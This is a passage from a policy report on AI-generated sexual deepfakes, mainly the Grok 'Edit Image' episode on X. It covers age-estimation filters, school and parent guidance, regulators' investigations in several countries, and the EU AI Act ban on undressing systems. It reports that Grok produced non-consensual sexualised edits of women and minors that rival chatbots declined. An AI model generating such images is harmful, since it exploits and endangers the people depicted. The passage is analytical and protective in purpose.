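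A child cannot validly consent to a sexual picture of herself, and a parent cannot consent for her, so the difficult questions about consent that arise with pictures of adults do not apply. The maker's motive also matters less, because a boy who fakes a nude picture as a joke may still have made child sexual abuse material. Many teenagers seem to understand only part of this. Among those in the Common Sense Media survey who had seen AI-generated sexual content, 82% thought that making it without permission should be illegal, yet 23% considered it less harmful than real pornography because "no one gets hurt".

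The usual advice to save a screenshot can be dangerous when the image is a sexual picture of a child, because the copy may itself be illegal, even if someone keeps it as evidence. A pupil or teacher should instead write down the web address, account names and date, and leave the picture to the police or a service such as Report Remove.

### Stricter filters and the problem of guessing ages

OpenAI released the video generator Sora 2 in September 2025 with two enhanced safeguards, according to its *Sora 2 System Card*. The company restricted uploads of images showing realistic people and set stricter moderation thresholds for content involving minors. A threshold is the score at which a filter blocks a picture. For example, a company might block pictures of adults when the filter gives an 80% chance that they are sexual, but pictures of children at 30%. The lower threshold also blocks more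 harmless pictures of children, such as beach photos.

Separate thresholds work only if the system recognises that the person is a child. Software can estimate age from a face, but teenagers close to 18 are easy to misjudge. Suppose that the software is right on average and that its errors follow a bell curve, with about two thirds of estimates within three years of the true age. The three-year figure is invented, but it shows what happens when a company moves the age below which it treats someone as a child:

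| Cut-off for the estimated age | 15-year-olds mistaken for adults | 17-year-olds mistaken for adults | 22-year-olds treated as children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 16% | 37% | 9% |
| 21 | 2% | 9% | 37% |
| 25 | Less than 0.1% | 0.4% | 84% |

A cut-off of 25 would be very annoying if the company refused every edit of people who looked younger, because most 22-year-olds could not brighten their own graduation photos. It would cause almost no inconvenience if it applied only to sexualised edits, which the company should refuse for real adults as well.

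The relevant age is the person's age in the photo. Ashley St. Clair said that some of the pictures Grok users altered showed her as a minor, so proof that she is an adult now would not make those edits acceptable. A company should check the uploaded photo as well as the result, because an image generator can put a child's face on an adult-looking body, which a filter applied only to the finished picture can miss.

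A ban on sexualised edits does not stop other forms of bullying, such as a fake video of a boy wetting himself in class. Refusing all edits of children would stop these too, but would also prevent a father from removing a stranger from a birthday photo. The company running the editing tool cannot tell the father from a classmate. A narrower filter for humiliating edits seems better, though it will miss insults that only pupils at the child's school understand.

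### Age checks and default settings

Common Sense Media urges policymakers to consider age checks for AI tools that could produce sexual content. A service can ask for an identity document, estimate age from a selfie, or infer it from how someone uses the account. The first two methods require documents or face pictures from adults as well as children, and hackers may steal them. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained identity photos of about 70,000 users that a contractor had used for age-related appeals. An outside checking firm can reduce this risk by telling the service only whether the user is over 18 and then deleting the document.

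Age checks make sense for features that produce adult content, such as Grok's "Spicy Mode", but they are a weak defence against deepfakes of children. An adult can pass the check and then upload a child's photo, and a 14-year-old can use his older brother's account. A tool that refuses to make sexualised edits of real people deals with both cases without requiring users to show ID.

Stricter default settings also protect children with little loss of privacy. X, for example, could have disabled its "Edit Image" button on pictures from teenagers' accounts and kept @Grok from posting altered versions in their threads.

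Phone makers could set defaults too. The IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s* urges swift action on technology that blocks nudity on teenagers' phones. Such software could recognise a faked nude whether it came from an undressing site or a chatbot. If the check runs entirely on the phone, nobody else has to receive the picture, but the software will still make mistakes.

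### What schools, parents and children should hear

Hong Kong's privacy regulator, the PCPD, published a toolkit for schools and parents on 17 December 2025, a week before X's edit button appeared. Its *Privacy Commissioner's Office Publishes (1) Guidance on Handling Abuse of AI Deepfakes* (2025) advises schools to avoid publishing photos that clearly identify individual pupils. It also advises them to share pictures only through systems such as a parent portal, regularly delete old ones and choose a crisis team in advance.

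The toolkit puts the affected pupils' well-being first after an incident. It tells staff to keep evidence confidential, tell pupils to stop sharing the picture and delete it, and contact the police if they suspect a crime. It also tells schools to find out whether the people shown had consented, which makes sense for a comic video of a classmate but not for a sexual one.

If a child is a victim, parents are advised to reassure the child, make the child's accounts private, ask platforms to remove the picture and watch for blackmail. PCPD may be able to help with removal. If the child made or shared the picture, parents are advised to have the child stop and delete it, and to explain the harm and the possible legal consequences.

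Other organisations offer similar help. Student Privacy Compass' *A School Administrator's Guide to Addressing Deepfakes* (2025) includes a self-assessment of how ready a US school is to handle deepfakes. LGfL, a British education charity, suggests replacing face-on portraits with group shots, photos taken over the shoulder, or drawings. This makes it harder for strangers to find source material, but classmates can still take their own photos.

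Children need shorter messages that suit their age. An eight-year-old could learn to ask before changing someone's photo and to tell an adult about an upsetting picture. A 15-year-old needs to know that a fake nude of a classmate can be a crime, that deleting it does not remove copies already shared, and where to get help. eSafety advises schools to add deepfakes to their existing lessons on consent and to explain that fabricated content can cause real harm.

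The fourth principle asks organisations that develop or use image generators to provide such information, but these examples come from regulators and non-profits. A company could give the same warning, with a link to a helpline, when it refuses a request to undress someone, because the person making the request needs to see it.

### Do lessons change behaviour?

In the Common Sense Media survey, 44% of teenagers said that school had taught them nothing about identifying fake or AI-generated content, and only 20% had ever discussed AI-generated sexual content with a trusted adult. Among those who had seen such content, 42% would feel comfortable talking about it to a parent, but only 13% to a teacher or school counsellor.

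The survey also asked what would make teenagers more likely to tell an adult. Between 47% and 59% chose each of four assurances, including that the adult would not blame them or take away their devices. Schools that talk only about punishment may therefore hear of fewer cases. Clear rules still matter, because pupils may feel they can act without consequences if staff seem unaware, as Sameer Hinduja of the Cyberbullying Research Center told the AP in a report carried by PBS. A school can promise support to anyone who reports a picture and still discipline the person who made it.

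These answers do not show whether lessons prevent deepfakes. A good test would compare schools that introduce the lessons now with similar schools that introduce them a year later. Researchers would have to survey pupils anonymously about what they had made rather than count official reports, because a successful lesson could increase the number of reports.

Worry seems to change what teenagers do online. Two thirds of those surveyed were at least somewhat worried about appearing in a sexual deepfake. Of those who were worried, 38% said they were now more careful about what they posted, 30% had made their accounts private and 9% had deleted accounts. But these are possible victims limiting their own activity, and a useful lesson would have to change how the people who make deepfakes behave.

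### Children's data in law

The GDPR's introductory text says that children "merit specific protection" of their personal data, but few of its articles deal only with them. A company that relies on legitimate interests must give particular weight to a child's interests, even if the child doesn't use its service. This extra weight makes little difference to sexual fakes, which the company could not justify for adults either, but it matters more for humiliating pictures without sexual content and for training AI models on family photos.

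Article 8 sets the age at which children can agree on their own to an online service's use of their data, if the service relies on consent. The default is 16, but countries can set it as low as 13, as the UK has. A British 14-year-old can therefore give this consent for her own account, but her consent does not make a sexual picture of her lawful. Under Article 17, a woman of 20 can ask a social network to erase pictures she posted at 13, before anyone misuses them as source photos.

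Hong Kong's law has a similar effect. PCPD (2026) explains that making or sharing a deepfake may break the law if it goes beyond the purpose for which the data was collected. A clear example would be a deepfake made from a portrait that a school took for its newsletter.

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child makes children's best interests a primary consideration in decisions that affect them. It binds governments, and the United States, where xAI is based, has not ratified it. Privacy regulators have turned the principle into more practical advice for companies. The UK ICO's Children's Code sets 15 standards for online services that under-18s are likely to use. The standards include impact assessments and high-privacy default settings, and courts must take the code into account where relevant. A service that cannot establish its users' ages with enough certainty should apply the standards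 to everyone, which can make identity checks unnecessary. Ireland's regulator published similar principles in 2021.

Both regulators wrote their codes mainly for children who use a service, but a girl in a deepfake may have no account with the image generator, so its default account settings may not protect her. She depends more on the general duties in the GDPR. Ireland's inquiry into X, for example, covers Articles 5, 6, 25 and 35, according to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*, and none of these is specific to children. Regulators could close this gap in their codes by telling companies to assess the risks to children who appear in other people's uploads.

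## What have other privacy regulators done?

By early December 2026, Canada's federal regulator was apparently the only signatory that had completed an investigation of Grok. The UK and Ireland had open investigations, and Brazil had ordered X to stop Grok from making sexualised pictures of children and of adults who had not consented. Italy had acted against an undressing service before the Grok episode began. Most of this work started before the signatories published the joint statement on 23 February.

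| Date | Authority | Action | Legal ground | Latest reported position | Before or after the joint statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2025 | Italy | Urgent order against the undressing service ClothOff | GDPR principles of lawfulness, fairness and accountability | Provisional limit on the use of data | Before |
| 18 December 2025 | Italy | Warning to users of deepfake services | GDPR Articles 5, 6 and 9 | Published 8 January 2026 | Before |
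| 15 January 2026 | Hong Kong | Contact with Grok's operator | Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance | "Under deliberation" on 15 January | Before |
| Reported 25 January 2026 | Korea | Preliminary review of Grok | Korean privacy law | Preliminary stage in January | Before |
| 3 February 2026 | UK | Investigations of X's Irish company and xAI | UK GDPR and Data Protection Act 2018 | Under way on 8 October | Before |
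| 11 February 2026 | Brazil | Order to X about Grok's sexualised pictures | General Data Protection Law, alongside consumer protection | Order issued, separate proceeding opened | Before |
| 17 February 2026 | Ireland | Inquiry into X's Irish company | GDPR Articles 5, 6, 25 and 35 | No decision announced by early December | Before |
| 23 July 2026 | Italy | Decision on a broadcaster's AI-altered clips | Data protection law | Further use barred, no fine | After |
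| Later in 2026 | Brazil | Monitoring of AI apps and app stores | Decree 12.976/2026 | Monitoring opened | After |

The table is probably incomplete. Jahangir wrote in late February that investigations were under way in at least eight countries, a count that seems to include investigations by prosecutors and media regulators. Privacy regulators also often contact companies before announcing anything.

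### The UK's investigations of X and xAI

On 7 January 2026, a spokesperson for the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) said it had asked X and xAI how they were complying with data protection law and protecting people's rights. The ICO would "quickly assess" whether to go further after reviewing their response, according to its *Statement in response to Grok AI on X* (2026).

On 3 February, 27 days later, the ICO opened formal investigations of X Internet Unlimited Company (XIUC), X's Irish company, and X.AI LLC, the developer of Grok. RPC's *ICO opens formal investigations into X’s data processing regarding Grok AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, sorts the questions under examination into three groups:

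- whether the companies had a lawful basis for using people's data, used it fairly and told people enough about it;
- whether Grok's design included suitable measures to stop it making intimate or sexualised images from personal data;
- whether the companies identified and reduced the risks of manipulated pictures of real people.

Transparency may be the hardest of these duties for the companies to meet. If a stranger uploads a woman's holiday photo to Grok, she may have no account there and no reason to read xAI's privacy policy. Other developers will probably learn most from the ICO's view of Grok's design, because it could show how good a filter has to be, which the joint statement doesn't specify.

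The ICO planned to gather evidence from both companies and analyse their legal bases, technical choices and safeguards, in contact with Ofcom and foreign regulators. It can demand information, assess a company's practices, impose fines and order changes through an enforcement notice. Such a notice could require the companies to stop using data unlawfully in the UK, whereas Canada's Commissioner could only recommend that they suspend Grok Imagine.

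The ICO said at the outset that it had not reached a view on whether there was enough evidence of a breach. The investigation was still under way on 8 October, according to *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026), and the ICO had apparently announced no outcome by early December.

The ICO promised a quick assessment but has taken ten months, which is a long time and twice as long as the Canadian investigation took. The comparison is a little unfair because Canada's Commissioner examined only sexualised deepfakes, relied mainly on written answers and could not impose a penalty. The ICO is also examining how the companies developed Grok, and its evidence has to be strong enough for a tribunal because the companies can appeal against a fine or an order. But xAI has changed its filters repeatedly since January, so the longer the case takes, the less the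 findings will apply to the product people are using.

### Ireland's inquiry on behalf of the EU

After several weeks of contact with XIUC, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) told the company on 16 February that it was opening an inquiry, and announced the inquiry the next day. It concerns sexualised images of people in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) that appeared on X and that users apparently made with the platform's Grok features. Deputy Commissioner Graham Doyle called it a "large-scale inquiry" into some of X's fundamental obligations.

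Ireland leads the investigation because X has its EU operations there. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the regulator in the country of its main European establishment. *Musk's Grok chatbot faces EU privacy investigation over sexualized deepfake images* (Chan, 2026) calls the case an EU privacy investigation, which is accurate in effect even though Irish officials run it.

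Other national regulators can still influence Ireland's final decision. Ireland's regulator must first send a draft to the regulators of other countries where the case affects people, and they have four weeks to object. If it does not accept a serious objection, the European Data Protection Board settles the dispute with a binding decision. The French, German and Dutch regulators, which signed the joint statement, can take part in this process, as can Spain's national regulator, which did not sign. None of them would normally open its own GDPR case against X.

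Italy's regulator said on 8 January, before the inquiry began, that it was working with Ireland's regulator on Grok, according to *Italy’s privacy watchdog warns Grok over deepfake AI content*, a Reuters report published by Dunya News.

The Irish regulator's list of four GDPR articles omits Article 9, on sensitive data, although the announcement leaves room to add it. The omission could simplify the case, because the regulator could find that X had no legal basis for digitally undressing a woman without first deciding whether a bikini picture reveals anything about her sex life.

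Canada's finding that X Corp. delayed its impact assessment of Grok Imagine may be useful in Europe. The delay was not in itself a breach of PIPEDA, but a missing assessment can breach the GDPR. XIUC may have written a separate assessment for Europe, so the Canadian finding does not show whether one was missing there.

The inquiry covers XIUC and Grok's functions within X. Grok's standalone app and website, where users made more graphic pictures, appear to be outside it. The one-stop shop applies only to companies with an establishment in the EU. If xAI has none, any national regulator in the EU could itself investigate the standalone service. Italy's regulator took similar action in 2025, when it restricted the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek.

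Ireland had apparently announced no decision by early December. Once it has a draft, consulting other regulators could add months. The European Commission has a separate case over Grok under the Digital Services Act. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) calls that case a "critical stress test" for the law.

Two recent Irish announcements are separate from the image inquiry. In November, the regulator asked X to stop training AI models on information about third parties that Grok Bot, X's AI agent, had gathered. X confirmed that it had suspended the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), which cites Politico. On 4 December, the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) announced that several companies had committed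 not to train models on people's private communications.

Both matters concern training data, while the February inquiry concerns the pictures that Grok made and X published. Still, they suggest that informal pressure can be much quicker than an inquiry, at least when the regulator asks for something as specific as a pause in training. X stopped without a formal decision, but a company that pauses voluntarily doesn't have to admit wrongdoing or pay a penalty, and the regulator sets no precedent.

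### Brazil's order to X

Brazil's authorities moved faster. On 14 January, the country's data protection agency, the ANPD, received a complaint from Erika Hilton, the lawmaker who had also reported Grok and X to prosecutors. She argued that Grok let users edit other people's pictures without effective checks on consent, age or legitimate purpose. The ANPD, federal prosecutors and the national consumer office, Senacon, then sent X a joint recommendation.

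*The Grok case in Brazil*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, lists several of Brazil's demands. X was to set up procedures within 30 days to find and remove existing pictures, give people accessible ways to exercise their rights and report abuse, and write an impact assessment specific to Grok's synthetic content. It was also to immediately and permanently suspend accounts involved in making such pictures. The joint statement, published a few weeks later, sets no deadlines and does not mention impact assessments.

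X replied that it had deleted thousands of posts and suspended hundreds of accounts, TRT World reports. On 11 February, the three bodies concluded that this was not enough. X had provided no evidence, technical documentation or monitoring mechanisms to show that its measures worked, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority, Federal Public Prosecutor’s Office and National Consumer Secretariat* (2026). Preliminary tests also indicated that people could still generate and circulate sexualised pictures of children and non-consenting adults. The authorities ordered X to prevent this immediately and gave it five days to comply or risk legal action and fines.

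The number of deleted posts was a weak answer, because deletion happens after the harm and the authorities wanted X to stop Grok from making the pictures. Canada's Commissioner raised a similar objection to the companies' evidence in June. The Brazilian tests also fit what Reuters reporters found in late January.

The ANPD opened a separate administrative proceeding to examine possible breaches of Brazil's General Data Protection Law in more depth. IAPP thinks the agency's technical note on the case could matter well beyond Grok, and asks whether synthetic images now count as biometric data in Brazil. The European reading of that term generally excludes ordinary photographs. If Brazil's is broader, stricter rules could apply to many harmless AI images as well as faked nudes.

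### Early steps in Hong Kong and Korea

On 15 January, Hong Kong's privacy regulator, the PCPD, said it was contacting the organisation responsible for Grok about the chatbot's potential to generate indecent or malicious content. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data announced investigation into Grok* (2026) says such content could contravene the territory's privacy ordinance and its six data protection principles. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data investigation into Grok* (2026) lists the matter as "under deliberation" as of the same day. "Investigation" may be too strong a word, since what the PCPD announced was contact with the company.

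Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) also began cautiously. The Korea Times (2026) reported on 25 January that the PIPC had started a preliminary review of whether a violation had occurred and whether it had jurisdiction, and would open a formal investigation only after that review. The PIPC can impose heavy penalties for violations, and its news headlines include a record fine of about 625 billion won against the retailer Coupang over data breaches.

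On 23 February, the PIPC announced that it had joined the statement. The Asia Business Daily's *International Data Protection Authorities Join Forces on Grok-Driven Deepfake Concerns* describes the statement as a joint response to services "such as Grok", a link the signatories avoided in the text.

### Italy's cases against an undressing service and a broadcaster

On 1 October 2025, almost three months before the "Edit Image" button appeared on X, Italy's regulator, the Garante, issued an urgent order against AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3 Ltd., a company in the British Virgin Islands that runs ClothOff. ClothOff's users upload a photo of a clothed person and receive a fake nude, with options to change the pose or swap faces. *The Italian Data Protection Authority blocks ClothOff* (Liguori and Ciapparelli, 2025) describes three main violations.

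The company had no effective measures to keep minors off the service or to stop users from uploading photos of children. It also lacked proper technical and organisational measures for handling data, including biometric data, about the people in the uploaded photos. It marked its pictures with the word "Fake", but the mark was barely visible and easy to remove. The Garante treated this as a breach of the GDPR's fairness and accountability principles, without waiting for the EU's separate labelling rules to take effect.

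For the people in the photos, the findings on minors and data handling matter much more than the watermark. They also suggest how a regulator can use the GDPR against a service that exists only to undress people in photos, without having to decide how good its filters should be.

The order immediately limited the processing of Italian users' data. This protects fewer people than it seems to, because the people pictured are usually not the users. For example, someone in another country can still upload a photo of an Italian woman.

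Enforcement is also difficult. Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna of the Future of Privacy Forum told Jahangir that the cases against Clearview AI, a US facial recognition company, were a "cautionary tale". The UK, Canada, Australia and several EU countries investigated Clearview, but it said it had no presence in Europe. She thinks enforcement in such cases is virtually impossible without help from authorities in the company's own country. The working group's co-chairs were more optimistic and pointed out that Clearview had left the Canadian market. ClothOff's operator seems even harder to act against, since it sells little besides the product regulators want to stop.

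In July, the Garante Privacy's *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026), a summary of the regulator's annual report, still described the ClothOff measure as provisional. It also shows that the regulator received 854 reports in 2025 about intimate material that someone had shared or threatened to share without consent, more than in 2024. In the most common cases, unidentified people demanded money or more sexual material. The total includes real pictures as well as fakes.

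The Garante also referred 65 suspected crimes to prosecutors in 2025, up from 16 in 2024. Of the 65, 54 concerned sexually explicit images or videos shared without consent. A privacy regulator can therefore help against individual abusers as well as companies, although the annual summary does not give the results of these referrals.

On 23 July 2026, after the joint statement, the Garante barred the broadcaster R.T.I. from further using the personal data of Enrico Mentana, news director of the rival channel La7, in AI-altered clips. The satirical programme *Striscia la Notizia* had aired the clips. PPC Land's *Mediaset faces 30 day deadline after Italy bans Mentana deepfakes* (2026) reports that R.T.I. received a formal warning but no fine.

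The Garante stopped the clips even though they contained no sexual content, the news director is a public figure, and satire often benefits from the GDPR's exceptions for artistic expression. Broadcasters therefore can't assume that putting a deepfake in a comedy programme makes it lawful. The Garante imposed no fine, which suggests it saw the case as much less serious than deliberate abuse. But a ban on further use still restricts speech, and courts may have to decide how far regulators can take this approach.

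### Guidance to companies

In 2025, the ICO set up a programme to supervise companies that develop large general-purpose AI models. It chose 11 based on their risk of breaking the rules, their share of the UK market and their use of higher-risk training data. Stan reports that ten had made or promised changes by 8 October 2026: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Cohere and Stability AI. The companies are to explain their use of people's data more clearly and make data rights easier to exercise, and their safeguards will undergo tougher checks.

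The eleventh company was xAI. The ICO paused its work with xAI under the programme when it opened the formal investigation, presumably to avoid negotiating with a company it might have to fine. This is still awkward, because the developer whose image generator caused the most alarm has made no commitments under the programme, while the ICO is monitoring those made by the other ten companies.

The commitments cover personal data in general, so they may do little to prevent deepfakes. Stability AI, for example, helped create Stable Diffusion, a family of models used to make many of the fabricated sexual images on 4chan. Better information and stronger data rights will not remove models that people have already downloaded.

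The ICO also said that the way companies train models today makes it difficult to comply with UK data protection law, and that it is raising the problem with the government. This is in tension with the joint statement, in which the ICO and the other signatories told organisations that they must follow existing law. If ordinary training methods are difficult to reconcile with that law, regulators need to explain how companies could comply, as well as remind them that they must.

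Brazil's regulator, the ANPD, has started to examine companies more widely. It says it will check how far AI apps, other apps and app stores have implemented new rules, especially those on transparency, default settings, the duty of care and systemic risks. The aims include protecting women online and preventing the unauthorised spread of intimate content. A parallel ANPD exercise covers other internet services and includes content unsuitable for children.

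Including app stores is sensible because developers of undressing apps have little interest in safeguards but need somewhere to find customers. The ANPD presents the monitoring as preventive and says the results will inform later enforcement. If it publishes the results for each company, regulators elsewhere could use them too.

### Advice to the public

On 18 December 2025, Italy's regulator, the Garante Privacy, issued a warning, a step between advice and enforcement. *Delibera 18 dicembre 2025* (2026) warns everyone who uses AI services to make content from other people's real voices or images that doing so without a lawful basis, and without first giving those people clear information, would probably breach the GDPR. The warning covers individuals and companies that act as controllers or processors, and mentions possible penalties.

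The GDPR allows regulators to warn in advance that planned processing is likely to break the law. Such a warning makes it harder for a user to plead ignorance later, though it is not a finding of guilt. The GDPR does not cover purely personal or household activity, so a boy who makes a fake image and shows it to nobody may not be covered.

The Garante adopted the text five days before X began to roll out the edit button and published it in Italy's official gazette on 8 January, at the height of the Grok episode. The text names no service, although its timing makes it look like a response to Grok, and the regulator later named Grok among the services it had in mind. It pays particular attention to voices. The dangers it mentions include fraud, defamation and impersonation, but it does not specifically address nudity. It would apply directly to someone who makes a fake video of a shopkeeper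 taking a bribe.

The same document reminds developers to consider data protection when they design such services. It is aimed mainly at users, however, whereas the joint statement is addressed almost entirely to organisations. Both approaches are necessary, because the threat of a penalty may deter users, but the woman in the picture often cannot identify the user responsible.

Some regulators have offered gentler advice to the public. Garante Privacy's *Deepfake* page has a short guide to fakes that "steal" a person's face. The regulator has also run a campaign and a podcast for parents who constantly post photos, videos and ultrasound scans of their children. Korea's PIPC has published privacy guidelines for users of generative AI, though nothing in their title indicates a particular focus on images.

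Hong Kong's advisory on protecting personal data when using AI chatbots helped to inspire a joint advisory by Guernsey, Jersey and the Isle of Man. The working group's co-chairs described this to Jahangir as "the power of partnership in action".

The three island offices could build on another regulator's work and publish one text for all their residents, who use the same apps as everyone else. Sharing public advice is the easiest kind of cooperation, because it contains no confidential evidence and no authority has to accept another's findings. British and Irish investigators would benefit more from seeing, as far as the law allows, the internal documents that Canada's Commissioner obtained from X and xAI. The ICO has said it will work with foreign authorities on Grok, but neither it nor the Irish regulator appears to have said whether they have exchanged such evidence.

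## How do AI, online safety and criminal laws divide the work with data protection law?

Three other kinds of law apply to some of the same pictures. The EU's new ban under its AI Act is mainly aimed at companies that supply image generators, online safety laws at the platforms where pictures spread, and criminal laws at the people who make or share them. Some of their penalties are stronger than those in data protection law, but these laws cover fewer pictures. The EU ban, for example, does not apply to most pictures of women in bikinis, which made up much of what Grok produced last winter.

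### The EU's ban on undressing systems

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, did not originally prohibit undressing tools. In 2026 legislators added a ban to a bill meant to simplify the Act. Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* credits the ban to Michael McNamara, the Irish member who steered the bill through the European Parliament. The ban took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), so it cannot be used to punish anyone for the Grok pictures of the previous winter.

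*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits companies from supplying certain AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their consent. A parallel rule covers systems that make child sexual abuse material.

Consent must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", and it must cover the particular generation or manipulation. A woman who let a friend photograph her on a beach has not agreed to a nude version of the photo, and someone who agrees to one nude picture for an art project has not agreed to a video.

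A supplier can break the ban in two ways. The simpler is to supply a system whose intended purpose is to make such material. An undressing service like ClothOff breaks the ban this way because it sells fake nudes, unless it has a reliable way to collect and prove the consent of the people shown.

The second situation concerns general image generators and has two conditions. First, the forbidden material must be a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical modification. Second, the system must lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent that outcome and to correct misuse that people observe or report. A generator that can draw nudes is therefore legal if its safeguards are good enough. An occasional failure doesn't automatically make a generator illegal, since it may not be reproducible.

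Under the regulation's introductory text, safeguards are reasonable if they suit the specific system, and adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of forbidden material, even when users try to get around the safeguards in foreseeable ways. The examples in the text include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. Because the effect must be demonstrable, it is not enough for a company to only describe its filters, as X Corp. and xAI mostly did in Canada.

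### What the ban leaves out

The introductory text limits intimate parts to the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. It expressly excludes realistic pictures of partly nude people whose intimate parts are not visible. The prompt "Put her in a bikini" would therefore usually produce a picture outside the ban, though a very small bikini might expose enough to fall within it. Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for editing her face into the picture whether or not the ban covers it.

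The ban also leaves out cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, and edits that expose no more of a person than the original did, such as brightening an existing nude photo. It still covers a believable nude in an absurd setting, such as a politician on the moon, because only the person has to look realistic.

The ban on use applies only to a "deployer" that uses a system to make forbidden material. Under the AI Act, people who use AI for personal, non-professional reasons are not deployers. An advertising agency that faked a nude of a rival's employee would break the ban, but a person who faked a nude of a colleague for his own amusement would not, though he might be committing a crime.

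### Fines and enforcement

The maximum fine under the AI Act's ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €700 million, compared with €400 million under the GDPR. Small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two amounts, so an undressing service with a turnover of €1 million could be fined at most €70,000. That seems too little for a business whose whole product is illegal. Authorities can also have a prohibited system withdrawn from the market, which is a more serious threat to such a service.

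The Commission's AI Office enforces the ban when the system and its underlying model come from the same corporate group, or when the system is built into a very large platform. Grok on X fits both descriptions, so the Commission would handle it. National authorities would deal with most small apps that run on another company's model.

On 3 December, a day after the ban took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular undressing sites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too short to judge a law that depends on investigations and orders. But many of the operators are offshore and had more than four months' notice after the regulation was published in July, so few are likely to leave the EU market voluntarily.

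### Is the test too vague?

The regulation sets no acceptable failure rate for safeguards, and its wording is slightly inconsistent. The binding article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" forbidden material, while the introductory text also allows safeguards that sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A developer whose filters miss 1% of forbidden requests cannot tell from either phrase whether it may sell its product in the EU. Because it could be fined 7% of turnover, it may well block far more than the law requires, including lawful art and medical images.

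The uncertainty is greatest for developers who let anyone download their models, because they lose control over how people use them. Much would depend on whether switching off a built-in filter, or training the model further on a few dozen nude photos, counts as "significant technical modification", which the regulation does not define. It is also unclear when a model on its own becomes an "AI system", because the AI Act treats a model as only one component of a system. A large company can pay lawyers to work through these questions, but a university group might decide not to release its model.

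The legislators dealt with part of this problem by writing that the ban should not stop developers from building the technical ability to generate images, and that corrective measures must be reasonable given how a developer releases a system, "such as open-source releases". A small developer can still clean its training data and test the model before publishing it. Exempting open models completely would also have been a serious mistake, because people use downloadable models to make much of the fabricated sexual imagery on 4chan.

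A fixed failure rate would not clearly have been better, because companies could choose easy test prompts to meet it, and a rate that was strict in 2026 might be lax two years later. The state-of-the-art test becomes stricter as filters improve. It also lets a regulator compare a company with its competitors. In January, that comparison would have counted against xAI, because rival chatbots declined the requests that Grok accepted from Reuters reporters. The test's vagueness is a drawback, but the Commission could reduce it by publishing worked examples, especially for open models.

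The best argument for the ban is that it applies before anyone has been harmed. AlgorithmWatch (2026) supported it in April because existing rules such as the Digital Services Act mainly address how pictures spread on platforms. Data protection law also covers how pictures are made, but only when a company processes someone's data. A developer that sells undressing software for customers to run at home may never receive their photos, so regulators would struggle to hold it responsible for the edits. The ban applies to the developer once it puts the software on the EU market.

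### Online safety law and the cases against X

Online safety laws require platforms to assess and reduce the risk that illegal content will spread. Regulators normally judge whether a platform's systems were good enough rather than ruling on individual images.

In the UK, Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened an investigation of X's Irish company on 12 January. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the investigation originally covered whether X had properly assessed the risks of illegal content and of harm to children, protected users from both, and handled complaints properly.

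On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content, so child sexual abuse material remains part of it. Ofcom set aside the duties to protect children from harmful content without making any findings on them. It had found that, under specific conditions, accounts that had not passed an age check could still access some pornography behind X's age gates, which X fixed immediately. This problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok, so narrowing the case should help Ofcom decide the more important questions sooner.

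Ofcom was still gathering evidence in October and aimed to publish another update by the end of the year. If it finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it must issue a provisional notice and let X respond before making a final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of the company's qualifying global revenue, whichever is higher. If a very serious breach continues, Ofcom can also ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to withdraw from a platform, or internet providers to block it. The ICO has no comparable power to cut off a platform's income.

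However, Ofcom cannot investigate everything Grok makes. The Online Safety Act covers content that users share with each other or that appears in search results. As Ofcom (2026) explained in February, a picture that a chatbot makes in a private conversation, without searching the internet, is generally outside the Act. If the picture is pornographic, the service must keep children from seeing it, but the Act does not protect the woman in it. Ofcom therefore said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. The ICO can investigate this, because data protection law applies to making the picture as well as sharing it.

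The European Commission opened its case over Grok under the Digital Services Act on 26 January. The Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the serious risks their services create and to undergo independent audits. The Commission is examining whether X did this properly for Grok, including whether it assessed the risks before adding the chatbot's features to the platform. This risk assessment resembles a privacy impact assessment, but it covers the spread of any illegal content as well as risks to people whose data X uses. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

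### Criminal law in three countries

Criminal law is the main way to punish the person who typed the request. It applies even to people whose private use falls outside the GDPR, and it can lead to prison. But police have to identify the person, and a prosecutor has to prove the case to a much higher standard than a regulator does. Convicting one user also doesn't change the image generator.

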